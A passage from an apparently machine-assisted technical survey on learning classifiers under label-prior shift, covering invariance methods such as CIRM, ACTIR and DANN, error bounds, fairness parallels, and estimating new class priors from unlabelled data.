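where the offset a_{j,e} may change with the environment. A linear predictor Σ_j c_j · X_j has a mean, given Y, of (Σ_j c_j b_j) · Y + Σ_j c_j a_{j,e}. Matching the means therefore requires Σ_j c_j a_{j,e} to be the same in every source environment. The distribution of Y does not appear in this condition, so it can change freely.

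With m source environments, the condition gives at most m − 1 independent equations, so some unstable combinations survive if the offsets can vary in more than m − 1 directions. Likewise, in the normal model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the environmental features have means Y · μ_e, matching each class separately removes those features from a linear predictor when there are more environments than environmental dimensions, provided the means vary enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues need the same number of environments for linear IRM, but the result for class-wise matching still holds when the class prior varies.

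CIP does not use the target's features, so Chen and Bühlmann propose conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), which uses the CIP prediction in place of the missing target labels. Suppose X1 equals Y plus noise, X2 equals Y plus an offset plus noise, and the average of Y is 2 higher in the target than in a source environment. Both features rise by 2 on average even though neither mechanism has changed, so a method that matched raw feature means would wrongly reject both.

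CIRM first subtracts the part of each feature that the stand-in explains. If CIP relies on X1, the residual of X2 is effectively X2 − X1, whose mean equals the offset and does not depend on Y. If new equipment in the target has also raised the offset by 3, the residual rises by 3, so CIRM can detect the change without target labels. This works only if X1 is stable in the target as well as in the sources. If the new equipment also affected X1, CIRM would treat that change as a change in the label.

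Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, report that CIRM's guarantees cover shifts in the label's mean, while the evidence for changes in its noise variance comes from simulations. This matters for classification because a change in the frequency of a binary label usually changes both the mean and the variance. With labels of −1 and +1, raising the frequency π of the +1 label from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the mean from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.36. Chen and Bühlmann find that CIRM can help when some features cause the label and others are effects of it, but Du and Xiang describe the general mixed problem as still open.

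### Separating stable and adaptable features

A spurious feature can be very useful in a particular environment if the learner knows how it relates to the label there. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, therefore keep such features in a separate part of the model. Their method, ACTIR, learns a stable predictor g and a set of adaptable features h. The prediction in environment e, expressed as log-odds, is

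f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X).

Only the linear map M_e changes between environments. In a new environment with no labels, a learner can use g alone. With a few labelled examples, it can also fit M_e, which needs little data because it is linear.

The learner does not know which features belong in g and which in h, so ACTIR uses two clues. One is the way the predictor is built. A feature whose effect on the log-odds changes between environments needs a changing coefficient, and only h has one. The other is a consequence of the causal graph. Jiang and Veitch assume that the stable part of the features has no causal effect on the unstable part, as when someone can change the object in a photograph without changing the background. They prove that if g depends only on the stable part and h only on the unstable part, then

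g(X) ⟂ h(X) | Y.

Without this condition, a spurious feature could influence both parts of the model. In the two-bit model, X1 and X2 are independent given the label, so g can use X1 and h can use X2. If g were X1 + X2 and h were X2, then within each class their covariance would equal the variance of X2, which is 0.36 when β = 0.1.

Testing full conditional independence is hard, so ACTIR penalizes the quantity

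C = E[ g(X) · ( h(X) − E[h(X) | Y] ) ].

Subtracting the class average of h makes C the covariance of g and h within each class, averaged over the classes. C is zero under conditional independence, but it can also be zero when a positive covariance in one class offsets a negative one in the other. The average is weighted by class frequency, so in an environment with 90% positives, the penalty mostly reflects the covariance among the positives.

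Training then solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another. The model computes a shared representation Φ(X). A fixed linear map W_b selects the stable coordinates, so g = W_b Φ, and a separate map W_e provides the adjustment for each environment. The objective is

minimize over Φ:  Σ_e [ γ · R_e((W_b + W_e)Φ) + (1 − γ) · R_e(W_b Φ) ]

subject to:  W_e ∈ argmin_W [ R_e((W_b + W)Φ) + λ · C(W_b Φ, WΦ, Y) ] for every training environment e.

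The first risk is low when predictions are accurate after adjustment, and the second is low when predictions from g alone are accurate. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. The constraint requires each adjustment to be the best available for its environment, taking the penalty on C into account. Jiang and Veitch do not solve this inner problem exactly. They penalize the squared gradient, as IRMv1 does, but take the gradient with respect to W_e.

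The structure can accommodate label-prior shift, although their paper does not set out this calculation. In the two-bit model, the log-odds given both features are

X1 · log 3 + X2 · log[(1 − β_e)/β_e] + log[π_e/(1 − π_e)].

If h contains X2 and a constant, M_e can supply the last two terms. The coefficients on X2 and the constant are both 2.20 in the high-prior environment, and they are 1.39 and −2.20 in the low-prior one. The stable predictor is X1 · log 3 in both environments. The constant is trivially independent of g given the label, and it acts as a free intercept for each environment.

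Jiang and Veitch first tested ACTIR with fixed class frequencies. On a synthetic version of the two-bit problem where the spurious correlation reverses at test time, IRM and ACTIR both reached about 75% accuracy with no target labels. After fine-tuning on ten labelled test examples, ACTIR rose to 89.3%, close to the 90% achievable with the reversed spurious feature, while IRM stayed at 74.3%. On Colored MNIST without adaptation, ACTIR reached 70.3%, compared with 60.0% for IRM and 28.2% for ordinary training.

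They then let the class frequencies differ, using VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources with five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. Each column gives the test accuracy on one source after training on the other three:

| Method | Caltech | LabelMe | SUN | VOC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| IRM | 95.4% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
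| MAML | 96.8% | 64.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| ACTIR | 95.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 74.1% | 76.5% |

MAML is a general method for training models that adapt quickly, and it makes no causal assumptions. ACTIR's average is less than one percentage point above that of ordinary training and practically the same as MAML's. The results support Jiang and Veitch's modest claim that ACTIR still works reasonably well with unequal class frequencies. They do not measure how well ACTIR handles label-prior shift, because the photographs also differ in style and composition between sources, and the experiment has no version with equalized frequencies. Jiang and Veitch also say that the trained models still lack formal guarantees.

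### Later anticausal methods

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) proposes ACIA, which learns two levels of representation. The lower level captures how the label and the environment together produce the data, and the upper level is meant to keep only what is stable given the label. Training minimizes the worst risk over the environments plus two penalties. One compares the average upper-level representation between environments, and the other compares predictions with what the causal model implies under an intervention on the label.

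The first penalty in Behnam and Wang, as printed, averages the class means over the labels before comparing environments, so differences in one class can cancel differences in another. With equal weights on the two classes, the means of X2 in the two-bit model average to zero in both environments, so X2 would incur no penalty. Behnam and Wang describe the aim as matching the representation for every label, which would require taking the norm of the difference within each class before summing over classes. Their code may do this.

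They report 99.2% test accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST. This version must lack the usual 25% label noise, which would limit a predictor based on shape to 75%, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. Camelyon17 is a more realistic test, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. In their table, ACIA scores 84.4% and the best competing method scores 65.5%, although they give 87% for ACIA in the text.

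However, this comparison may understate how well the competing methods can perform. Behnam and Wang report 60.5% for ACTIR and 52.0% for IRM, whereas Jiang and Veitch obtained 77.7% and 71.6% on the same dataset. Against Jiang and Veitch's figure for ACTIR, the improvement would be about 7 points instead of 19, and differences in training could account for some of that.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, raise a different objection to the earlier work. Methods that match distributions within classes, including the one in *Prominent roles of conditionally invariant components in domain adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), assume that a suitable transformation of the features exists but do not construct it. Goddard and Xiang construct one from an effect of the label whose mechanism is stable. They look for a feature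 X_C and a set of other features X_S such that

E_e[ X_C | X_S, Y ] is the same in every environment.

This is within-class matching of a mean, with some other features also held fixed. It allows the learner to work out the new posterior from unlabelled data. Suppose a blood test coded as −1 or +1 averages 0.5 among sick patients and −0.5 among healthy ones, and that a cough gives no further information about the test result once we know whether the patient is sick. If the test averages 0.3 among coughing patients in a new hospital, the proportion p of them who are sick satisfies

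0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = 0.3,

so p = 0.8. The labels in the training hospitals provide the 0.5 and −0.5, and the new hospital needs to provide only test results and symptoms. The answer allows for the new class prior automatically.

With more than two classes, the method needs a stable effect for each class beyond the first, or an additional assumption about the form of the posterior. It also has to search over exponentially many combinations of features. The search favours combinations whose average residuals agree across the training environments and whose estimated risk on the test features is low.

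Goddard and Xiang's classifier averaged about 95% accuracy, against about 45% for an ordinary neural network, in two-class simulations where the mechanism that produces the label changed between training and testing. They also used a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which light from a coloured lamp passes through polarizing filters to sensors. The task was to classify the lamp's green brightness into three levels from the other measurements. Each environment restricted the brightness to a low, medium or high range without changing the optics, which is close to a pure label-prior shift in a physical system. The neural-network version of their method had the highest accuracy for every choice of test environment. The comparison did not include a standard classifier corrected for the new class frequencies, which could also have used the unlabelled test data.

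### When matching discards useful features

Within-class matching assumes that some useful feature has a stable distribution given the label. This assumption can fail even when every mechanism is stable, because a class may contain several subtypes whose proportions vary between environments. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. If 75% of the cases in one hospital are severe and 25% in another, the symptom occurs in 80% of sick patients in the first and 60% in the second. A strict matching penalty would penalize the symptom as if it were spurious. Recording severity and matching within each subtype would solve the problem, but many datasets have only the coarser label.

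The condition can also be stricter than prediction requires. In the earlier two-scanner example, reweighted IRM can keep the scanner type, but within-class matching cannot, because the share of patients on each scanner changes within both classes.

Sometimes every feature changes a little, as when each hospital uses a different camera. Suppose the error rate of X1 in the two-bit model is 0.25 in one environment and 0.26 in the other. Its class means then differ by 0.02, compared with 0.2 for X2, so its squared difference is a hundredth as large. A moderate λ would suppress X2 and barely affect X1. Exact matching with a linear predictor would give a multiple of X1 − 0.1 · X2, in which the two changes cancel. The sign of this predictor still follows X1, so it does little harm. With a third environment, usually no such combination would cancel all the changes, and only a constant predictor would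 match exactly. The strength of the penalty therefore matters a great deal, and the natural way to choose it is with labelled data from a held-out environment.

The most serious error is to use the penalty when the features cause the label. In Wang and Veitch's second experiment, X1 causes Y, and P(Y | X1) is the same everywhere. The mean of X1 among positives is 0.93 when 90% of examples have X1 = +1 and −0.5 when 10% do. This difference of 1.43 is about seven times the difference of 0.2 for X2 between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The penalty would therefore remove X1, the feature a robust predictor should use, before it removed X2. Veitch and colleagues prescribe a different penalty for causal problems in which a hidden common cause links the label to the spurious factor.

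## Why matching the overall feature distribution also fails

Matching features within each class requires labels from every environment, but a new hospital may have thousands of scans and no diagnoses. Many methods therefore aim for marginal invariance, which means that the overall distribution of the represented features is the same in every environment. This can be checked without labels. Under label-prior shift, however, a disease that becomes more common should change the overall distribution of its symptoms. A method that removes this change must discard information about the disease.

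### Domain-adversarial training

Marginal matching is common in domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment. A well-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues (2016), uses an adversary like the one for within-class matching but applies it to all examples together. DANN trains this discriminator to predict the environment from φ(X), and trains φ both to make the discriminator fail and to help a classifier on the source data. If even the best discriminator does no better than chance, φ(X) has the same distribution in both environments.

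This seems to avoid the difficulty with IRM, because marginal invariance does not mention the label or its frequency. A standard error bound also seems to support it:

target error ≤ source error + distance between P_S(φ(X)) and P_T(φ(X)) + λ*.

Here S is the source and T is the target, and λ* is the lowest total error that any single classifier on φ can achieve across the two environments. DANN reduces the first two terms. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, researchers often treat λ* as a constant, although it depends on φ.

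Matching can make λ* much larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature. In the source, the feature is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is positive in the right half of that interval. In the target, it is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is positive in the left half. A rule that predicts a positive label between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either environment. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1. They now match perfectly, but each value has opposite labels in the two environments, so the two error rates of any classifier sum to 1.

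The classes are equally common in that example, so marginal matching can fail even without label-prior shift. It also fails in the two-bit model when π = 0.5, because the spurious feature X2 is then +1 half the time whatever its error rate β. A representation that keeps only X2 therefore satisfies marginal invariance, even if the relation between X2 and the label reverses.

### A bound from the class frequencies

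With unequal class priors, every marginally invariant representation leads to errors. Suppose φ has the same distribution in environments 1 and 2. Any classifier built on φ then predicts +1 for the same proportion q of examples in both. The actual proportion of positives is π_e, and the gap between π_e and q can only come from mistakes, so the error rate in environment e is at least |π_e − q|. Adding the two environments gives

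error_1 + error_2 ≥ |π_1 − q| + |q − π_2| ≥ |π_1 − π_2|.

For class priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the error rates of any classifier on a marginally invariant representation sum to at least 0.8 across the two environments, even if the original features determine the label exactly. If such a classifier makes no mistakes in the hospital where 10% of patients are sick, it also labels only 10% as sick in the hospital where 90% are, so it misses at least 80 sick people in every 100 patients there. A classifier that follows X1 does better, with an error rate of 0.25 in each environment, for a total of 0.5.

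In the two-bit model, only a constant representation has exactly the same distribution in the high-prior and low-prior environments used earlier, so exact matching discards all information about the label. A penalty that merely discourages differences also fails. Between the two environments, the frequency of +1 changes by 0.40 for X1, by 0.56 for X2 and by only 0.05 for the product X1 · X2. The penalty therefore favours the product, which carries no information about the label because X1 and X2 agree equally often in both classes.

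Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar example to warn against marginal matching, with a class prior of 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target. They conclude that target accuracy would be at most 20%, which appears to be a slip. After matching, a classifier that is perfect on the source would predict +1 for half of the target examples, so its target accuracy would be between 40% and 60%. Their main point still holds, since ordinary training on the source would do better in their example.

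Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ* with a more informative term, the average difference between the posteriors in the two environments. Matching the feature distributions can reduce the bound's distance term to zero, but the average posterior in each environment then equals its class prior, so the posterior term is at least |π_1 − π_2|.

### Approximate matching

In practice, training rarely makes the feature distributions exactly equal. The argument above still works if we subtract the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of feature values:

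error_1 + error_2 ≥ |π_1 − π_2| − TV(P_1(φ(X)), P_2(φ(X))).

The proportion of examples that the classifier labels positive can differ between environments by at most this distance. X1 is +1 in 70% of examples in one environment and 30% in the other, so the distance for X1 is 0.4. The bound is therefore 0.4, while the actual total error is 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues state their lower bound in terms of the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

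d_JS(P, Q) = √[ ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M) ],

where KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P/M) over draws from P. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound is

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ · [ d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(φ(X)), P_T(φ(X))) ]²,

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. The first distance measures the change in class frequencies, which the learner cannot control. The second measures how far apart the represented features still are. Better matching reduces the second distance and so raises the minimum total error.

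The proof compares the true label frequencies with the predicted ones. The distance between the true frequencies in the source and the target is at most the sum of three parts:

- The distance between true and predicted frequencies in the source, which is at most the square root of the source error.
- The distance between the predicted frequencies in the two environments, which is at most the distance between the features, because the classifier computes its predictions from them.
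- The distance between predicted and true frequencies in the target, which is at most the square root of the target error.

Moving the middle part to the other side gives a lower bound on the sum of the two square roots. The stated result follows because (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²).

With exact matching and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, this bound is about 0.27, much weaker than 0.8. For X1 it is only 0.07. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest. Both bounds concern the underlying distributions, so more data cannot help. Using a different feature map for each environment cannot help either, as long as the mapped features match and share a classifier.

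Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between three image collections, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four source–target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, since digit frequencies differ between the collections. On its own, though, it is weak evidence about label-prior shift, because the images also look different and DANN may have aligned the wrong digits for that reason. Zhao and colleagues report a similar decline on artificially unbalanced data.

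### Conflicts between the three invariances

The bound shows that marginal invariance conflicts with accurate prediction. It also conflicts with each of the other two invariances when the class prior changes. Suppose a representation of a binary problem has class-conditional invariance, and write p₊(h) and p₋(h) for the probability of the value h in each class. The overall probability of h is

P_e(h) = π_e · p₊(h) + (1 − π_e) · p₋(h).

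Between two environments, the overall feature distribution changes by (π_1 − π_2) · (p₊(h) − p₋(h)). Marginal invariance requires this difference to be zero for every h, so when π_1 ≠ π_2, p₊ and p₋ must be identical. The representation then has the same distribution in both classes and carries no information about the label.

Marginal and posterior invariance contradict a changed prior directly. Averaging the posterior over the feature values gives the class prior:

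P_e(Y = +1) = Σ_h P_e(h) · P_e(Y = +1 | h).

If neither factor on the right changes, the class prior cannot change either. By the earlier lemma, only representations that separate the classes perfectly can have both properties in the remaining pair, class-conditional and posterior invariance.

| Invariances required together | Representations that remain when a binary class prior changes |
|---|---|
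| Class-conditional and posterior | Only those that separate the classes perfectly |
| Marginal and class-conditional | Only those with no information about the label |
| Marginal and posterior | None |

With more than two classes, a useful representation can have both marginal and class-conditional invariance. If cats become more common and dogs less common while the total share of animals stays the same, a representation that separates animals from vehicles but not cats from dogs can have both properties. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that the two are incompatible if the feature distributions of the classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. The animal-vehicle representation violates this condition because it gives cats and dogs the same distribution.

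Luo and Ren also prove that no representation can make the joint distribution of φ(X) and Y equal in two environments with different class priors. The joint distribution determines the frequency of each label, and transforming X does not change that frequency. They conclude that invariant representations are insufficient and that the learner must also correct for the labels.

Some predictors can still perform well despite this result. Equal joint distributions would guarantee that every classifier on φ has the same risk in both environments, but a learner needs only one good classifier. Luo and Ren show that if φ has class-conditional invariance and the classes do not overlap, some classifier makes no errors in either environment. When the classes overlap, some error is unavoidable, but, as with X1, it need not grow under the shift.

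Marginal invariance is natural in one causal structure described by Wang and Veitch, where a hidden variable influences both the label and a spurious factor, while the stable features help cause the label. Their example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people may write differently and also judge reviews more generously, and their proportion may differ between books and electronics. Features unaffected by mood can then keep the same overall distribution even if the frequency of "helpful" changes. But the bound on total error still applies. Wang and Veitch also warn that in this structure there may be no single predictor that is reliable in every environment, even after the learner has removed the spurious factor.

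### Weighting the classes before matching

We can make marginal matching compatible with label-prior shift by first weighting the source data so that its class frequencies equal the target's. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bases this approach on the assumption of generalized label shift, which says that some representation has the same distribution within each class in both environments. This is class-conditional invariance between one source and one target. It generalizes ordinary label-prior shift because the raw features may change within classes, for example from synthetic images to photographs.

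Give every source example with label y the weight

w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y).

If φ satisfies the assumption, it has the same distribution in the weighted source as in the target. The learner can therefore weight the source and match the two overall distributions without labels for individual target examples. It still needs the target's class frequencies, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate during training from the classifier's predictions.

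In the two-bit model, with the low-prior environment as the source and the high-prior one as the target, positive source examples get a weight of 9 and negative ones 1/9. Weighting raises the frequency of X1 = +1 in the source from 0.30 to 0.70, which matches the target exactly. It raises the frequency of X2 = +1 from 0.26 to 0.74, but the target frequency is 0.82. The remaining gap of 0.08 shows that X2 is unstable.

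Weighted matching can still miss a spurious feature when changes in the two classes cancel. If the target has balanced classes, X2 is +1 half the time in both the weighted source and the target, whatever its error rates, so weighted matching accepts it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching implies class-conditional invariance if each class occupies its own region of the representation and these regions are the same in both environments. They also show that this invariance holds approximately if some classifier has low error in both environments, but checking the target error requires target labels.

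When the assumption holds, it gives an upper bound on error:

error_S + error_T ≤ 2 · (largest error rate within any class in the source).

For the classifier that follows X1, this is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals its actual total. But matching the marginals exactly without weights forces the total to be at least 0.8.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added weights to three existing methods, including DANN. To create larger differences in class frequencies, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table shows average target accuracy for DANN:

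| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | Weighted DANN, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, reduced source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Synthetic to real images (VisDA) | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, reduced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home objects, reduced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

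Weighting helps only slightly when the class frequencies are similar and much more when they differ. On the reduced Office-Home data, unweighted matching is barely better than no adaptation. On 100 artificial tasks made from different subsets of digits, weighted DANN did better than DANN every time, by 6.6 percentage points on average, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in class frequencies.

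Tachet des Combes and colleagues also applied the true weights to one part of the training objective at a time, and the results suggest that the matching itself caused most of DANN's drop in accuracy. On the digits with a reduced source, weighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the matching loss raised it to 94.4%. They also found that unweighted DANN merged classes that were more common in the target with classes that were less common there, as expected from a method that forces the proportions to agree.

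These accuracies are the best each method reached at any point in training, measured with target labels. A practitioner without those labels could not choose the stopping point this way. Tachet des Combes and colleagues used this measure because DANN gets worse during training, so this gives DANN an advantage in the comparison.

Wang and Veitch later argued that class-weighted methods beat marginal matching because the benchmarks are mostly anticausal. The gains therefore don't justify using class weights in every domain adaptation problem.

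Luo and Ren extended the theory and proposed a version that matches distributions with kernels instead of an adversary. They show that the difference in risk between the weighted source and the target is at most a constant times the sum of two terms: the remaining difference in class frequencies, and the average difference between the source and target feature distributions within each class. Unlike an earlier bound by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, theirs covers any bounded loss and has no factor that grows with the number of classes.

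They also argue that class-conditional invariance is necessary for the posteriors to agree after weighting. Their theorem assumes that the represented features differ between environments no more than the weighted class frequencies do. The earlier two-scanner example violates this assumption, and its posteriors agree after weighting even without class-conditional invariance.

### The same conflict in fairness

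Fairness research compares groups of people, such as women and men, instead of environments. Three of its standard criteria are the three invariances applied to predictions: independence is marginal invariance, separation (also called equalized odds) is class-conditional invariance, and sufficiency is posterior invariance.

A group's base rate, the proportion of its members with a positive label, corresponds to the class prior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, showed that versions of separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A test like X1 satisfies separation because its accuracy within each class is the same in both groups, but it violates sufficiency because the probability that a positive result is correct depends on the base rate.

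Makar and D'Amour (2022) connect these criteria to robustness in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. In their example, pneumonia and the patient's sex both influence a chest X-ray, and the association between pneumonia and sex can vary between populations. They prove that a predictor satisfying separation has the same risk however this association changes, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same. If the average loss among sick patients is the same for women and men, changing the proportion of women among the sick doesn't change that average, and the same applies to healthy patients.

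They also prove that the best predictor with this stable risk satisfies separation. Such a predictor may be less accurate than an unrestricted one on data like the training data, because it does not use sex to predict pneumonia. But independence conflicts with the best stable predictor whenever pneumonia is associated with sex. If the disease is more common among women, an informative predictor that treats equally sick people alike will give women higher predictions on average.

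Makar and D'Amour sampled real chest X-rays so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. Pneumonia prevalence was 30% overall, but about 79% among women and 5% among men. By the simple bound, if a classifier labels the same proportion of women and men as sick, its error rates in the two groups must sum to at least 0.75.

An ordinary neural network did best on test data like the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the association between disease and sex weakened or reversed. A penalty that pushed the features to be independent of sex was too strict, because disease and sex were associated. Another method used joint balancing weights, as Schrouff and colleagues did, to make disease and sex independent before matching the features of women and men. This method did worse than the ordinary network on test data like the training data, but better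 on the test data that differed most from it.

The parallel between groups and environments depends on several assumptions. Makar and D'Amour hold the label's overall frequency fixed, although they note that a weighted risk could extend the result to cases where it changes. They also assume that some part of the features carries all of the label's effect, is not influenced by sex, and can be recovered. They note that this can fail for electrocardiograms, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults. The causal direction also matters, because independence can be compatible with a robust predictor in some problems where the features cause the label.

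The conflict between separation and sufficiency also has different consequences in the two fields. Adding each group's prior log-odds to a stable score can make the probabilities correct within every group, but equally sick people in different groups then get different predictions, which may be unfair. When the groups are hospitals with different disease rates, a doctor usually needs this adjustment.

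## Predicting when the new class frequencies are unknown

A stable feature provides the same evidence about the label in every environment, but turning that evidence into a probability requires a class prior. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model from elsewhere may know how strongly each symptom points to a disease without knowing what fraction of its own patients have it. The hospital can keep the prior from the training data, use a cautious default, or estimate the prior from its unlabelled records.

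### The risk under a new prior

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in a new environment. Suppose that a predictor f uses only features whose distribution given the label is the same in both. Its average loss within each class then stays the same, so its new risk is

R_Q(f) = Σ_y Q(y) · E[ L(y, f(X)) | Y = y ] = E_P[ (Q(Y) / P(Y)) · L(Y, f(X)) ].

This is the training risk with each example weighted by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its training frequency. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses these weights to retrain a classifier for the new environment. The formula also implies that, if the loss is never negative, a fixed classifier's risk in the new environment is at most its training risk times the largest weight.

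The increase can reach this limit. In the two-bit model, the best classifier on X1 at π = 0.9 always predicts +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. If π falls to 0.1, negative examples get a weight of 9, and the error rate rises ninefold to 90%. The cross-entropy rises about sixfold, from 0.277 to 1.695. X1 still matches the label 75% of the time, and a classifier with the right prior would have a cross-entropy of 0.277, so the entire increase comes from the outdated prior.

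### Three ways to choose the prior

The table compares the three choices for a classifier on X1 whose training data had π = 0.9. The last row shows the best that an estimate of the new prior could achieve.

| Prior used for prediction | Loss at π = 0.9 | Loss at π = 0.5 | Loss at π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior (0.9) | 0.277 | 0.986 | 1.695 |
| Balanced prior (0.5) | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
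| True new prior | 0.277 | 0.562 | 0.277 |

Keeping the training prior is sensible if the class frequencies change only a little. In this example, it beats the balanced prior when the new π is above about 0.74. The balanced prior, which is the minimax choice for X1, protects against every possible prior but does much worse than the correct prior when one class is rare.

A rule based on even rough knowledge of the prior can do better than the balanced rule. If a hospital knows only that between 1% and 10% of its patients have a disease, and its test is as accurate as X1, the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over that range is the one calculated for a rate of 10%. Its loss is 0.277 if the true rate is 10% and 0.117 if it is 1%, compared with 0.562 for the balanced rule in both cases.

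An estimate of the prior does not have to be exact. Under logistic loss, using a prior ρ when the true one is π raises the loss by

KL(π ‖ ρ) − KL(P_π(X) ‖ P_ρ(X)),

with natural logarithms. The first term measures the error in the prior, and the second measures how much that error changes the distribution of the features. For features that separate the classes perfectly, the two terms are equal and the wrong prior costs nothing. For X1, using 0.8 when the truth is 0.9 raises the loss by only 0.03.

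### Estimation from a confusion matrix

The share of cases that a classifier labels positive reveals something about the class prior, even if many of those labels are wrong. Lipton and colleagues estimate the prior from this share and a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class. With two classes, let t be the proportion of positive examples that the classifier labels positive, and u the proportion of negative examples that it labels positive. The share of positive predictions in the new environment is then

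m = t · π + u · (1 − π), which gives π = (m − u) / (t − u).

Labelled training data give estimates of the classifier's true positive rate t and false positive rate u, which stay the same under label-prior shift if the classifier uses stable features. Unlabelled data from the new environment give m, the fraction of cases it classifies as positive. If the classifier is right 75% of the time in each class, t = 0.75 and u = 0.25. If it classifies 65% of the new cases as positive, the estimated prior is (m − u) / (t − u) = (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.8.

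The next step is to correct the classifier's output by subtracting the log-odds of the training prior and adding the log-odds of the estimated prior. If the training classes were balanced, this adds log 4 to every output. For a classifier that uses X1, the predicted probability of a positive label rises from 0.75 to 0.923 when X1 = +1 and from 0.25 to 0.571 when X1 = −1. The corrected classifier therefore always predicts +1, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

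The raw share of positive predictions can be a poor estimate of the prior. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data with 0.1% positive cases that suddenly labels 5% of patients positive in January. They suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a classifier with an outdated low prior will miss uncertain cases. If it detects half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients, the estimated rate is (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or about 10%.

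With more than two classes, there is one equation for each predicted class ŷ:

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ, y) · w(y), where w(y) = Q(y) / P(y).

Solving these equations means inverting the confusion matrix P(ŷ, y). Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true weights under three conditions:

- The distribution of the features given the label is the same in both environments.
- Every class in the new environment also occurs in the training data.
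- The confusion matrix is invertible, which a learner can check before deployment.

The estimator can still work when the classifier is biased or poorly calibrated, because the confusion matrix measures the classifier's errors. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that a 1966 epidemiology paper anticipated their estimator.

A weak classifier magnifies sampling error because the formula divides by t − u. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and a true prior of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03 for a classifier that is right 75% of the time in each class. For one that is right 55% of the time in each class, t − u is only 0.1 and the standard error is about 0.16. Matching the better classifier's precision would take about 27 times as many cases. The estimate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the weaker classifier labels 57% of cases positive, the formula gives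 1.2.

The general error bound of Lipton and colleagues has the same structure. It limits the squared error in the weights to an amount roughly proportional to 1/(nσ²), where n is the number of examples and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, σ is zero and the method fails. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class in the training data, so rare classes make the weights hard to estimate.

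Estimating the new class frequencies is usually worthwhile despite moderate sampling error. With 100 unlabelled cases, the standard error for X1 is about 0.1, and an error of that size raises the loss by 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the balanced prior.

A spurious feature does much more damage. Suppose a classifier follows X2, which matched the label 90% of the time in training but matches it only 10% of the time in the new environment. If the true prior is 0.8, X2 is +1 in 26% of the new cases, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.2. More unlabelled data would reduce the variance of this estimate without correcting its error. The same formula gives the correct value of 0.8 when applied to X1, so estimating the prior does not remove the need to find stable features.

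### Estimation by maximum likelihood

Another approach uses the classifier's predicted probabilities and looks for the prior that makes the new, unlabelled features most likely. Saerens and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in 2002. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe it as a form of expectation maximization (EM), a general method that alternates between inferring missing labels and updating a model. It starts with the training prior, π⁰(y) = P(y), and repeats two steps over the N new examples x_k:

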